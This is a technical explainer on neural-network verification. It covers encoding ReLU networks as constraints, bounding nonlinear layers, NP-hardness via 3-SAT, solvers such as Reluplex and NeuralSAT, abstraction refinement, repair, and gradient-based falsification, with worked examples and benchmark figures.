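Suppose the only known bounds on z1 and z2 were −10 and 10. The limits would become h1 ≤ (z1 + 10)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 10)/2, and the relaxation would allow y = 10. Specification B would no longer follow from the relaxation, so the solver would have to work through combinations of a1 and a2. With only four combinations, this is little work, but in a deep network the slack from one layer can loosen the bounds on the next.

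Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they make the verifier unsound. With u = 0.7, the input (1, 0) would have to satisfy h1 ≥ 1 and h1 ≤ 0.7, which is impossible. The encoding would exclude the network's real behaviour on that input and on (0, 1). The largest y it allows would be 0.7, so the solver would report that specification A holds.

Good bounds can also remove a ReLU's 0/1 variable. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and the encoding needs only h = z. If u is at most 0, the ReLU is always inactive and h = 0. Neither case occurs in the small network over the whole unit square. But if the specification covers only inputs with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4, then z1 lies between 0.2 and 1, and z2 between −1 and −0.2. Both ReLUs are then fixed, and the network reduces to y = x1 − x2. Shrinking ε in a local robustness query can also fix ReLUs in this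 way.

Some ReLUs are always active or always inactive, whatever the network's input. In an example from Isac and colleagues, the input to a second-layer ReLU is −2 times the output of an earlier ReLU. That output can't be negative, so the second-layer ReLU is always inactive. A bound on a ReLU's output can also tighten the bound on its input. If a ReLU has input z ≤ 7 and the solver derives that its output h ≤ 5, then z ≤ 5 as well.

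In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake applied mixed-integer verification to networks that other researchers had shared with them. α,β-CROWN still uses their formulation in its mixed-integer step, but, as Ladner and colleagues describe, it first computes tight bounds for the intermediate layers with its own bounding method.

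### Binarized networks as Boolean formulas

Some networks can be encoded without any real-valued variables. In a binarized network, which saves memory on phones and embedded devices, nearly all the weights are −1 or 1, and so are the values passed between blocks of layers. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) translate such networks into Boolean formulas, which contain only true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver can then look for values that make the whole formula true.

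One example is a node with two inputs, x1 and x2, each equal to −1 or 1. The node computes x1 − x2 − 0.5, applies batch normalisation, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. With the constants in the example, the output is 1 exactly when x1 − x2 is at least about −1.27. But x1 − x2 is always a whole number, so the encoding can round this limit up to −1 without changing the node's behaviour.

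Now let p be true when x1 = 1, and q be true when x2 = 1. The difference x1 − x2 can only be −2, 0 or 2, and it falls below −1 only if x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. The node therefore outputs 1 exactly when

p or not q

is true. The biases and batch-normalisation constants have disappeared, and the translation is still exact.

Nodes with more inputs follow the same pattern. After rounding, each one outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are true, with "not" in front of the inputs that have a weight of −1. To express "at least k" in Boolean logic, Narodytska and colleagues use a running count. Let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i items are true. Then

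r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) or (item i and r(i−1, j−1))

The first i items contain at least j true ones if the first i−1 do, or if the first i−1 contain at least j−1 and item i is true. A node with 100 inputs and k = 50 needs about 5,000 of these variables, so the formulas become very long. The formulas for networks with 500 hidden nodes had on average 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, where a clause is a group of items joined by "or".

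The SAT solver nevertheless did better than a solver given the same problem as linear constraints on whole numbers. For each of 200 images of handwritten digits, the solvers had to determine whether changing each pixel by at most one brightness level could change the predicted digit. Within 300 seconds per image, the SAT solver settled 180 queries and the whole-number solver 130. On harder queries, with photographs behind the digits and changes of up to three levels, they settled 107 and 67 respectively. The longer encoding therefore worked better here, probably because it suited the solver.

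Binarized networks are hard for some verifiers. The 2026 competition included 45 queries about binarized networks that recognise traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, PyRAT found one, and no tool proved any of the specifications. Narodytska and colleagues suggest their approach could in principle handle weights with any fixed number of bits, but they expect size to be an even greater problem there.

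### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

Linear constraints with a finite number of cases can describe only shapes made of finitely many flat pieces. ReLU has such a graph. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, does too, because it can be built from ReLU using max(s, t) = t + max(0, s − t). The graph of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is an S-shaped curve with no straight stretch, so no finite set of linear constraints can reproduce it exactly, even with 0/1 variables.

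One option is to replace the curve with short straight segments, as Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella did in 2010. Narodytska and colleagues describe that work as limited to small networks, for example with 20 hidden nodes. With this approach, the solver analyzes an approximate network, so its answer is sound for the original only if the encoding also allows for the gap between the segments and the curve.

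Many current tools instead enclose the curve between straight lines. Suppose z lies between 0 and 2. On this stretch the sigmoid curves downwards, so it lies above the line that joins its endpoints and below any of its tangents. Taking the tangent at z = 1 gives

0.500 + 0.190z ≤ h ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z

with rounded numbers. At its widest, the gap between the two lines is about 0.047. If the verifier splits the range at z = 1 and draws new lines for each half, the widest gap falls to about 0.012. α,β-CROWN uses splits of this kind for general nonlinear functions.

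Splitting a ReLU once at zero removes the gap entirely, while each split of a sigmoid only makes it smaller. A verifier can still prove a specification if the network meets it with a margin, but if the output comes right up to the limit, the gap may never become small enough. These methods are therefore not complete in general for sigmoid networks, even with unlimited time.

Softmax turns a list of scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that add up to 1:

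weight i = e^si / (e^s1 + … + e^sn)

Softmax turns scores into weights using exponentials and a division, and each weight depends on every score. When softmax is the last step of a classifier, the encoding can often leave it out. The highest score always receives the highest weight, so a query about the predicted class can use the scores directly. A specification that requires a weight of at least 0.9 is harder because it depends on the size of the weights as well as their order.

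The verifier can't drop the softmax inside a transformer's attention layers. Attention compares parts of the input, such as patches of an image, to determine how much each part should influence the others. An attention layer multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, passes the results through softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by further values that depend on the input. These products are nonlinear because both factors are variables, whereas each product in the earlier weighted sums had a constant factor.

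A verifier can enclose a product too. If s and t both lie between 0 and 1, their product w satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ s + t − 1, w ≤ s, w ≤ t

At s = t = 0.5, these constraints allow any w from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. An attention layer contains many such products, and the softmax between them adds further slack.

The competition's transformer benchmark illustrates the difficulty. Its two image classifiers have only two or three layers, with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the current input, which would have added another nonlinear step. The 200 queries allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its full range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

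ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark offers little evidence about whether those proofs are right, because its designers removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample. They warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound verdicts.

### Why the problem is hard

ReLU networks can be encoded exactly, but the resulting constraints may still take very long to solve. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding these queries is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers think none exists.

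Verification is in NP because a list of which ReLUs are active in a counterexample reduces the query to a linear program. A computer can solve that program quickly, but finding the right list is hard.

To prove the other half, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into verification. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause has three items joined by "or", such as

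(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r)

Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true. If we can quickly convert every such formula into a verification query with the same answer, a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

SAT ReLU, the competition's test set of 100 logic formulas, uses a construction inspired by that proof. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated random 3-SAT formulas with known answers and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. The first output shows whether the formula is true, and the second shows whether the inputs are true-or-false values.

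The units below are one way to build such a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one hidden unit. For the two clauses above, these are

k1 = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
k2 = max(0, 1 − (1 − x1) − (1 − x2) − x3)

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, a clause's unit equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is y1 = 1 − k1 − k2, so y1 ≥ 1 exactly when both clauses are true.

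This isn't enough, because the inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three items in any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit is 0 and y1 = 1. The query would then be satisfiable for every formula, including those that can never be true. The other 2v hidden units prevent this. Each variable gets two of them, which together compute

max(0, xi) − max(0, 2xi − 1)

For inputs between 0 and 1, this is zero only at 0 and 1, and it reaches 0.5 in the middle. The second output, y2, adds up these values for all the variables. The query is then

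0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 for every input, y1 ≥ 1, y2 ≤ 0

The last condition rules out fractions, so the query is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. In the example, v = 3 and c = 2, so the network has 2 + 6 = 8 hidden units. The input (1, 0, 0) is a solution because p is true, which satisfies the first clause, and q is false, which satisfies the second. The network has only one hidden layer, so the construction also shows that verification can be hard even for shallow networks.

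The hardness result also helps explain why proofs that no counterexample exists can be so large. No known form of proof is always short for unsatisfiable queries, and Isac and colleagues link the difficulty of proving unsatisfiability to NP-hardness.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

No sound and complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. A better encoding can't change this, because the result concerns the verification problem itself. It applies equally to SMT solvers, mixed-integer solvers and complete methods that work mainly with bounds.

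The result does not predict how long any particular network will take. For the ACAS Xu benchmark, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but no hardware could check 2^300 patterns one by one.

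Verifiers can avoid most of those patterns because ReLUs in the same network depend on each other. Duong and colleagues give an example with two hidden nodes:

x3 = max(0, −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)
x4 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

where x1 lies between −1 and 1, and x2 between −2 and 2. Taken alone, either node can be active or inactive. But if x4 is active, then x1 + x2 is above 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be above 0, and the sum that enters x3 is then at least 0.5. One choice has therefore settled both nodes. In a large network, a single choice may settle many others.

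Tools can handle even networks built from 3-SAT formulas at moderate sizes. The formulas in SAT ReLU have up to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses as variables, and four tools solved all 100 queries. Most of the others missed more proofs than counterexamples. NNV, its Python successor n2v, and PyRAT each found all 50 counterexamples, but PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable queries and the other two proved none.

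Conversely, the best tools can still fail on networks trained for ordinary tasks. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen selected 60 of the 60,000 local-robustness queries described earlier, deliberately including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Although these networks had been trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove, α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of the 60 in the competition, which was still more than any other tool.

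How hard a problem is for the solver also depends on how the network is written, not only on the function it computes. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but ReLUs that had been fixed as active or inactive can now be either. This does not change whether the specification holds, but it gives the solver more cases to consider.

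## How a solver searches for a counterexample and corrects false ones

The simplest complete search would solve a linear program for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs, or up to 2^n programs for n undecided ReLUs. With 40 undecided ReLUs, that is up to about 1.1 trillion programs, which would take about 35 years at a thousand per second.

Solvers avoid most of this work by deciding one ReLU at a time. In each decision, called a case split, the solver assumes one case, for example that the ReLU is active, and returns to the other later if it has to. After each decision, it checks whether any values still meet the constraints when the undecided ReLUs are relaxed. If none do, the solver can rule out every combination that includes the decisions made so far. A contradiction after 10 of 40 decisions rules out about a billion combinations in one check.

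### Reluplex

Reluplex puts off case splits for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a linear algorithm that keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may break the variables' limits, so the method repeatedly picks a variable outside its limits and moves it back, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on has room to move, the constraints have no solution.

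Katz and colleagues extended simplex by also letting a ReLU's output h temporarily differ from max(0, z), where z is its input. Their solver, Reluplex, first brings every variable within its limits. It then looks for a ReLU where h is not max(0, z), and changes either h or z to make them match. This may push another variable outside its limits, in which case the simplex steps start again.

For specification A, the search could go like this:

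| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y must be above 0.8 |
| Raise y, and h1 with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | h1 should be max(0, 0) = 0 |
| Raise z1, and x1 with it | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Nothing |

The last row is a real counterexample, (0.9, 0), and Reluplex has found it without a single case split.

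No series of repairs can satisfy the query for specification B, which requires y > 1.2. Reluplex therefore counts its repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. If the first ReLU is active, x1 is at least x2, so h2 = 0 and y = h1, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows y > 1.2, so the query is unsatisfiable.

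Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable as it goes, which can fix further ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

The 45 ACAS Xu networks were a natural test. Their designers wanted them to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The networks fit into 3 megabytes.

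Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer problems, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. They found from its logs that it timed out on exactly the queries for which it needed case splits. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. All eight queries were satisfiable, so this comparison shows only that Reluplex was better at finding counterexamples.

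In the main experiment, Reluplex also proved the requirement about not overreacting to a distant aircraft for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It proved two requirements about an aircraft directly ahead for all 42 networks tested, in an average of about 11 minutes for one and 5 minutes for the other. The longest proof for a single network took 50 hours. The 35 counterexamples to the requirement about the worst-rated option took an average of 39 minutes each to find.

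The proofs for those 41 networks needed about 1.5 million case splits, or roughly 37,000 per network, which is a negligible fraction of 2^300. The solving times are now of historical interest because the best tools of 2026 settle the same queries much faster.

### Learning from contradictions

A solver can trace a contradiction to a decision made before the latest one. Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and then finds that a variable's lower limit is above its upper limit. If the fifth split caused this, Reluplex can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth together. NeuralSAT also records the cause and can use that record in other parts of the search.

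The technique, conflict-driven clause learning, comes from SAT solvers. After each contradiction, the solver identifies which decisions caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Duong and colleagues demonstrate it on the network described above, with hidden nodes x3 and x4 and output x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1. The specification is x5 ≤ 0, so the solver searches for an input that makes x5 > 0.

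1. With both ReLUs relaxed, NeuralSAT can show only that x5 ≤ 1, which doesn't settle the query. It tries making x4 inactive.
2. Now x4 = 0, so x5 is at most −1. This contradicts x5 > 0, so NeuralSAT adds the clause "x4 is active" and undoes its decision.
3. The new clause makes x4 active, which in turn forces x3 to be active. No second split is necessary.
4. With both nodes active, x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 at most 2, x5 is at most −0.5. This is another contradiction, and there is no decision left to undo, so the query is unsatisfiable.

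In a larger network, the clauses can link decisions that are far apart. In another of their examples, the solver makes ReLU 5 inactive in its third decision and ReLU 1 active in its sixth. The existing clauses then force ReLUs 2, 3 and 4 to be active, but another clause says that 3 and 4 can't both be active. By tracing these steps back, the solver finds that the contradiction needs only two facts: ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive. The fourth and fifth decisions had nothing to do with it. The solver adds the clause

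ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 5 is active

and goes back to the third decision. ReLU 5 is still inactive there, so the new clause immediately makes ReLU 1 inactive. Whenever one of the two conditions comes up again, the solver can apply the clause without repeating the work.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search. In the experiments, it did so after 300 branches or 50 seconds, up to three times per query. A restart discards the current decisions but keeps the clauses, so the solver can try a different order of splits without rechecking what it has ruled out.

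Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 hard robustness queries about variants of an image classifier, after removing those that leading tools could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without, a gain of 53%. Both versions learned clauses, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding restarts to clause learning and does not measure the benefit of clause learning itself. α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses, solved all 60.

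The comparison with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning either. On the small ACAS Xu networks, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou each settled 184 of 186 queries. Marabou could not handle the larger image networks, and Duong and colleagues suggest that clause learning explains why NeuralSAT could. In the largest network, which had 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 of them, so a clause of that length could exclude up to 2^62,448 combinations. But many of those combinations may have been impossible anyway. NeuralSAT also used a graphics processor and a newer method for computing bounds, and these differences could account for much of its advantage.

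NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and fourth of thirteen in 2026. Ladner and colleagues rank it third for proofs in 2026, with 1,639, but seventh for counterexamples, with 998. They also count 94 NeuralSAT results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Looking ahead before a split

The order of splits matters too, because a good first split may settle dozens of other ReLUs in both cases, while a bad one leaves two problems nearly as hard as the original. Most solvers choose quickly, using a rough score for each ReLU. α,β-CROWN normally uses a more careful rule called Filtered Smart Branching, which shortlists some ReLUs and simulates one split on each.

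In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulating further ahead is worth the extra computation. Their method also starts with a shortlist, of 10 ReLUs in Marabou and 15 in α,β-CROWN. It splits on each candidate, then splits each of the two resulting cases again, computing new bounds each time. Because this takes a lot of computation, the solver does it only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below, and then returns to its usual rule.

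In Marabou, the score depends on how many other ReLUs become fixed. If a split fixes a ReLUs in one case and b in the other, its score is

ab / (a + b + 1)

A split that fixes 9 in one case and 1 in the other scores about 0.8, while one that fixes 5 in each scores about 2.3. Balanced splits score higher because the solver may have to finish both cases, and making only one easy leaves most of the work to be done.

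The simulations can also reveal facts about the network. For example, suppose the input to ReLU 2 is at least 0.1 when ReLU 1 is active and at least 0.3 when ReLU 1 is inactive. The input to ReLU 2 is then at least 0.1 in either case, so the solver can fix ReLU 2 as active. Davis and colleagues used this technique only in Marabou. They judged that it would not be sound in α,β-CROWN, because the bounding method there can produce looser bounds after a split.

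The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with a limit of 30 minutes per query. BaBSR and pseudo-impact are two of Marabou's existing rules for choosing splits.

| Test set | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (activation patterns) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
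| MNIST (digits, four networks) | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The paper reports up to 57% more solved queries, based on a rise from 30 to 47, but that result depended on the settings. When Davis and colleagues changed only the lookahead depth, four of the five alternatives solved 36 queries, a gain of 20%. On the digit networks the gains were small, and on two of them the solver solved a few queries fewer with lookahead under one of the rules.

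Lookahead helps most when the search is long. It slowed one easy query from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on simulations, but cut a hard one from 538 seconds to 66, including 7 seconds of simulations. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead improved on Filtered Smart Branching mainly in speed. It cut the average time for proofs that needed case splits by about 15 to 24%, but solved only one more query on each of two networks and no additional queries on the other four.

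A follow-up, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), uses the simulations only to discover facts and chooses splits by other rules. It looks for implications such as "if ReLU 1 is active, ReLU 2 is active", which holds if no solution has ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive. NeuralSAT can learn clauses of the same form, but only after it reaches a contradiction.

### A false counterexample from start to finish

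Besides ruling cases out, the relaxation can produce a solution. The solver then has to check whether the real network behaves as the solution describes.

For specification A, the solver may return the false counterexample from the previous section, (0.5, 0.5) with h1 = h2 = 0.5 and y = 1. It detects the error by running the network on that input, which gives 0.

Asking the solver for a different solution wouldn't help much. The relaxed upper limits on h1 and h2 always add up to 1, so the relaxation allows y = 1 at every input in the square. Real counterexamples exist only where the inputs differ by more than 0.8, in two corners that make up 4% of the square, and nothing in the relaxation directs the solver to them.

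The false counterexample shows where the relaxation is too loose. At (0.5, 0.5) the solver used h1 = 0.5, but the first ReLU outputs max(0, 0) = 0. Splitting on that ReLU into the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x1 removes the error. In the first case, h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2. The input (0.5, 0.5) now gives y = 0 and is no longer a solution. If the solver maximizes y, it returns (1, 0) with y = 1. Running the network on this input also gives 1, so the counterexample is real and specification A fails. The solver doesn't need to examine the second case.

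Only satisfiable answers need this check, because the relaxation leaves out none of the network's real behaviour.

### Simplifying the whole network

The same cycle, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), works with other simplifications. A verifier replaces the problem with an easier one that includes all the network's real behaviour, solves it, and runs the original network on any counterexample it finds. If the counterexample is false, the verifier makes the simplified problem more precise and tries again.

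CEGAR comes from model checking, which verifies hardware and software by exploring the states a system can reach. Even a small program may have too many states to explore one by one, so a model checker can group similar states. The simplified model may then contain a path to an error that the real program can't follow. In 2000, Edmund Clarke and colleagues showed how to use such false paths to decide which groups to split.

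In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella brought the idea to neural networks by refining their approximation of the sigmoid function after a false counterexample. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) describes Pulina and Tacchella's choice of refinement as arbitrary.

Elboher and colleagues simplify the network itself by merging nodes. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the general scheme using queries of the form ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P the input condition and Q the negated output condition. The verifier replaces N with a smaller network N′, keeping P and Q the same. It must choose N′ so that if ⟨N′, P, Q⟩ is unsatisfiable, ⟨N, P, Q⟩ is too. When Q has the form y > c, it is enough that N′ never outputs less than N on the same input.

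The small network shows how merging achieves this. The weights on x1 are 1 for the first node and −1 for the second, and the weights on x2 are −1 and 1. The merged node takes the larger weight for each input, so both become 1. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the two original ones, which is 2. The simplified network is

y′ = 2 · max(0, x1 + x2)

Because x1 and x2 are never negative, the merged node's value is at least as large as either h1 or h2, so y′ is never below y. Showing that y′ stays at or below 1.2 would therefore also prove specification B for the original network, but y′ can reach 4, at the input (1, 1). The original network outputs 0 there, so this counterexample is false, and the only possible refinement is to separate the two nodes again. The simplification added a round without helping. It would work better on nodes with similar weights, since replacing weights of 1.9 and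 2 with 2 changes little.

Merging nodes is safe only if raising the merged node's value changes the output in a known direction. In a deep network, raising a node's value might increase the output along one path and reduce it along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each node with up to four copies, without changing the function the network computes. All the outgoing weights of a copy have the same sign, and raising its value changes the output in only one direction. The verifier can then merge copies of the same type within a layer, taking the larger incoming weights if the copies raise the output and the smaller ones if they lower it. Copying expands an ACAS Xu network from 300 hidden nodes to as many as 1,200, but full merging leaves at most four in each of its six hidden layers.

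After a false counterexample, the verifier runs both networks on that input to find the original node that the merged node represents worst. It compares each original node with the merged node, multiplying the difference in each incoming weight by the difference in the nodes' values. In one example, three nodes have values of 1, 4 and 2, and the merged node has a value of 4. The largest products are 9 for the first node, 0 for the second and 4 for the third, so the verifier separates the first node from the merged node.

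The loop must end if the underlying solver always finishes. The method merges nodes only at the start and separates some in each later round, so after finitely many rounds the network computes the original function again. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), which adapts the idea to image networks, points out that the method is useful only if it reaches an answer before then.

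Elboher and colleagues tested their method by adding it to Marabou. On 90 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 20 hours each, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. For queries that both solved, the median time fell from 17.7 hours to 17 minutes. The method settled these queries on networks that averaged 385 nodes, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. These larger networks were still much easier to verify, so the number of nodes is a poor guide to difficulty.

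Of 900 local-robustness queries, the combination solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893. On the queries that both solved, the combination cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026. The method probably saves time when a rough version of the network is enough, and loses time when repeated refinement produces a network larger than the original. Running both versions side by side would be an obvious precaution.

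Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of rounds or the computation each one needs. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) introduces different ways of merging and separating nodes, and reports large speedups for both Marabou and Ehlers's solver Planet, especially on difficult queries. CLEVEREST-NN combines Elboher and colleagues' method with adversarial attacks, which look for counterexamples by running the network. If an attack quickly finds a false counterexample in the simplified network, the verifier can use that counterexample to refine the network straight away, without calling the slower solver.

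### Repairing the network

The term "counterexample-guided" also describes repair, a different loop that uses real counterexamples to change the network. A verifier finds an input on which the network fails, a training program adjusts the weights so that the network handles that input correctly, and the verifier checks the new network. Each round changes the network itself, rather than its approximation as in abstraction refinement, so proofs about the previous network no longer apply.

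Repair need not end, even in a very simple case. Suppose the small network has one adjustable weight s, so that

y = s(h1 + h2)

The parameter s starts at 1, and specification A requires y ≤ 0.8. After each counterexample, the training program reduces s just enough to satisfy the specification on all the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns the worst violation, (1, 0), the program lowers s to 0.8, which repairs the network in one round.

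But a verifier may return any violation. If it returns (0.9, 0), s becomes 0.889, and the network still fails at (0.95, 0). Fixing that input gives s = 0.842, and the network fails at (0.975, 0). The verifier can keep returning inputs that halve the distance to (1, 0) without reaching it. Each fix lowers s, but s stays above 0.8, so the specification never holds.

The loop ends if the specification covers only finitely many inputs and every repair fixes all the counterexamples found so far, because no input can then be a counterexample twice. This argument fails for real-valued inputs. David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter proved in 2023 that repair ends for some simpler models, such as linear regression. They also showed that it can go on forever in a more general setting, and left open whether it always ends for neural networks when the verifier returns the worst violation each time.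 In their experiments, common verifiers were still suitable for repair.

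## The case for searching by running the network

A counterexample is an input, so a program can search for one by trying inputs and confirm it with a single run of the network. This approach, called falsification, needs no variables for hidden nodes, no cases for the ReLUs and no relaxation. It also avoids the false counterexamples that relaxations produce, because the real network computes every output. On this view, only people who also want a proof that no counterexample exists need to encode the network.

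### Turning the specification into a score

A precise specification is enough to recognise a counterexample, but it gives no hint about where to look next. It helps to have a score that measures how close an input comes to breaking the specification. For specification A, the score can be

s = 0.8 − y

An input with s = 0.1 is closer to a violation than one with s = 0.6, and any input in the square with a negative score is a counterexample.

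For local robustness, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, subtract the best rival's score from the score of the correct class c:

F(x) = f_c(x) − max f_j(x), over every class j other than c

An allowed input x is a counterexample if F(x) is zero or less. The maximum in F lets a single score cover every rival class, without an "or" or separate queries.

A specification may also require several outputs to exceed their limits, so that y_i > c_i for every i. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *CLEVEREST*, multiply the margins together:

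J(x) = −(the product of max(y_i − c_i, 0) over every i)

The search tries to raise J, which reaches its highest value, 0, exactly when at least one requirement fails. If two requirements have margins of 0.5 and 2, J is −1. Cutting the smaller margin by 0.1 raises J by 0.2, while cutting the larger one by the same amount raises J by only 0.05. The formula therefore steers the search towards the requirement that is closer to failing.

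A search can also work without a custom score if a program first reduces the specification to robustness problems, as in DNNF. The framework in *DNNV* (2021) provides the same reduction for verifiers.

Scores can also cover more than the network's final output. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching for inputs that break rules such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign". It suggests using techniques from explainable AI to detect "red" and "octagonal" in an already trained network. A counterexample is an image that the network represents as red and octagonal but does not classify as a stop sign. This is still only a proposal in a short position paper, and an inaccurate detector for "octagonal" could produce misleading counterexamples.

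### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. Software for training networks can already compute gradients by working backwards through the layers. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at the centre of the input box and add random noise.
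2. Run the network, and stop if the output breaks the specification.
3. Otherwise, compute the gradient and move every input by a fixed step in whichever direction improves the score.
4. If an input has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest limit. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2. After a set number of steps, restart from a new random point.

Zhao and colleagues ran each attack from 10 starting points, taking 10 steps from each, so an attack tested at most 100 inputs. The step size was a quarter of each input's range.

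Suppose the attack on the small network starts at (0.6, 0.4), where y = 0.2. Raising x1 or lowering x2 increases y, so a step of 0.25 in each input leads to (0.85, 0.15), where y = 0.7. The next step would lead to (1.1, −0.1), but the projection moves that point back to (1, 0), where y = 1. The attack has therefore found a counterexample to specification A in two steps.

A search that starts at x1 = x2 never moves, because both ReLUs then have an input of exactly zero, where common software sets the slope to zero. Random noise almost always avoids this line, but a fixed starting point may lie on it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that runs 128 searches in parallel when a first, shorter attack fails. One search starts with every input at its lower limit, and another with every input at its upper limit. On the small network, these two searches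 would start at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and never move. The others start at random points, so they would almost always avoid this problem.

A search can also stop at a local maximum that isn't a counterexample. Suppose the output were y = 0.7h1 + h2. Any search that starts with x1 > x2 ends at (1, 0), where y is only 0.7, while one that starts with x2 > x1 finds the counterexample at (0, 1). Half of random starts fail, but the chance that ten independent starts all fail is only about one in a thousand.

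If Anderson and colleagues' tool, Charon, finds neither a counterexample nor a proof, it splits the input region and looks for both again in each part. In this example, restricting x1 to values below 0.5 would raise the share of successful starts from 50% to 75%. Anderson and colleagues report that Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmarks as ReluVal, another verifier, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

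Flat regions are more serious. Consider a network with a single ReLU,

h = max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.9), y = 10h

and the specification y ≤ 0.5 on the same square. The ReLU is inactive on 99.5% of the square, where y = 0 and the gradient is zero. An attack succeeds only if it happens to start in the remaining corner, and ten random starts manage this about 5% of the time. A solver would find the counterexample immediately. If it assumes that the ReLU is active, the query reduces to x1 − x2 > 0.95, which (1, 0) satisfies. The gradient at an inactive ReLU contains no information about what would happen if the ReLU were active, but the encoding does. This is probably the best reason to encode a network even when the only goal is to find a counterexample.

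### Searching without gradients

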